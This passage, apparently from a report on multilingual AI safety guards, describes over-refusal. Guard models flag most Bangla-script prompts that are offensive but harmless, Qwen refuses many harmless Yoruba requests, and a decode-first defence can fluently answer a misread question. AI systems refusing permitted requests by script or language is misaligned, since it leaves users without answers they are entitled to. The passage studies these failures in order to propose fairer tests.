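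Some guards also block prompts that are rude but deserve an answer. PolyGuard and IndicGuard flagged more than 60% of the Bangla-script prompts that Kabir and colleagues had labelled offensive but not harmful, compared with fewer than 30% of the romanised ones. The same request could therefore be answered or refused depending on its script.

A defence that decodes the request first can introduce less visible errors. If the model misreads an Arabizi message, the user may get a fluent answer to a different question, and counting refusals would not reveal the mistake. Bin Safi did not run the wrapper on harmless requests, so the rate of such mistakes is unknown.

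A fair test of any of these defences should therefore measure the harm gap. The harmless requests should come from people who write in the form being tested and should keep their irregular spelling. Some should contain alarming words used in an innocent sense. Aziz and colleagues measured how often models refused harmless requests in every language they tried to repair, and this revealed the high rate for Qwen in Yoruba.
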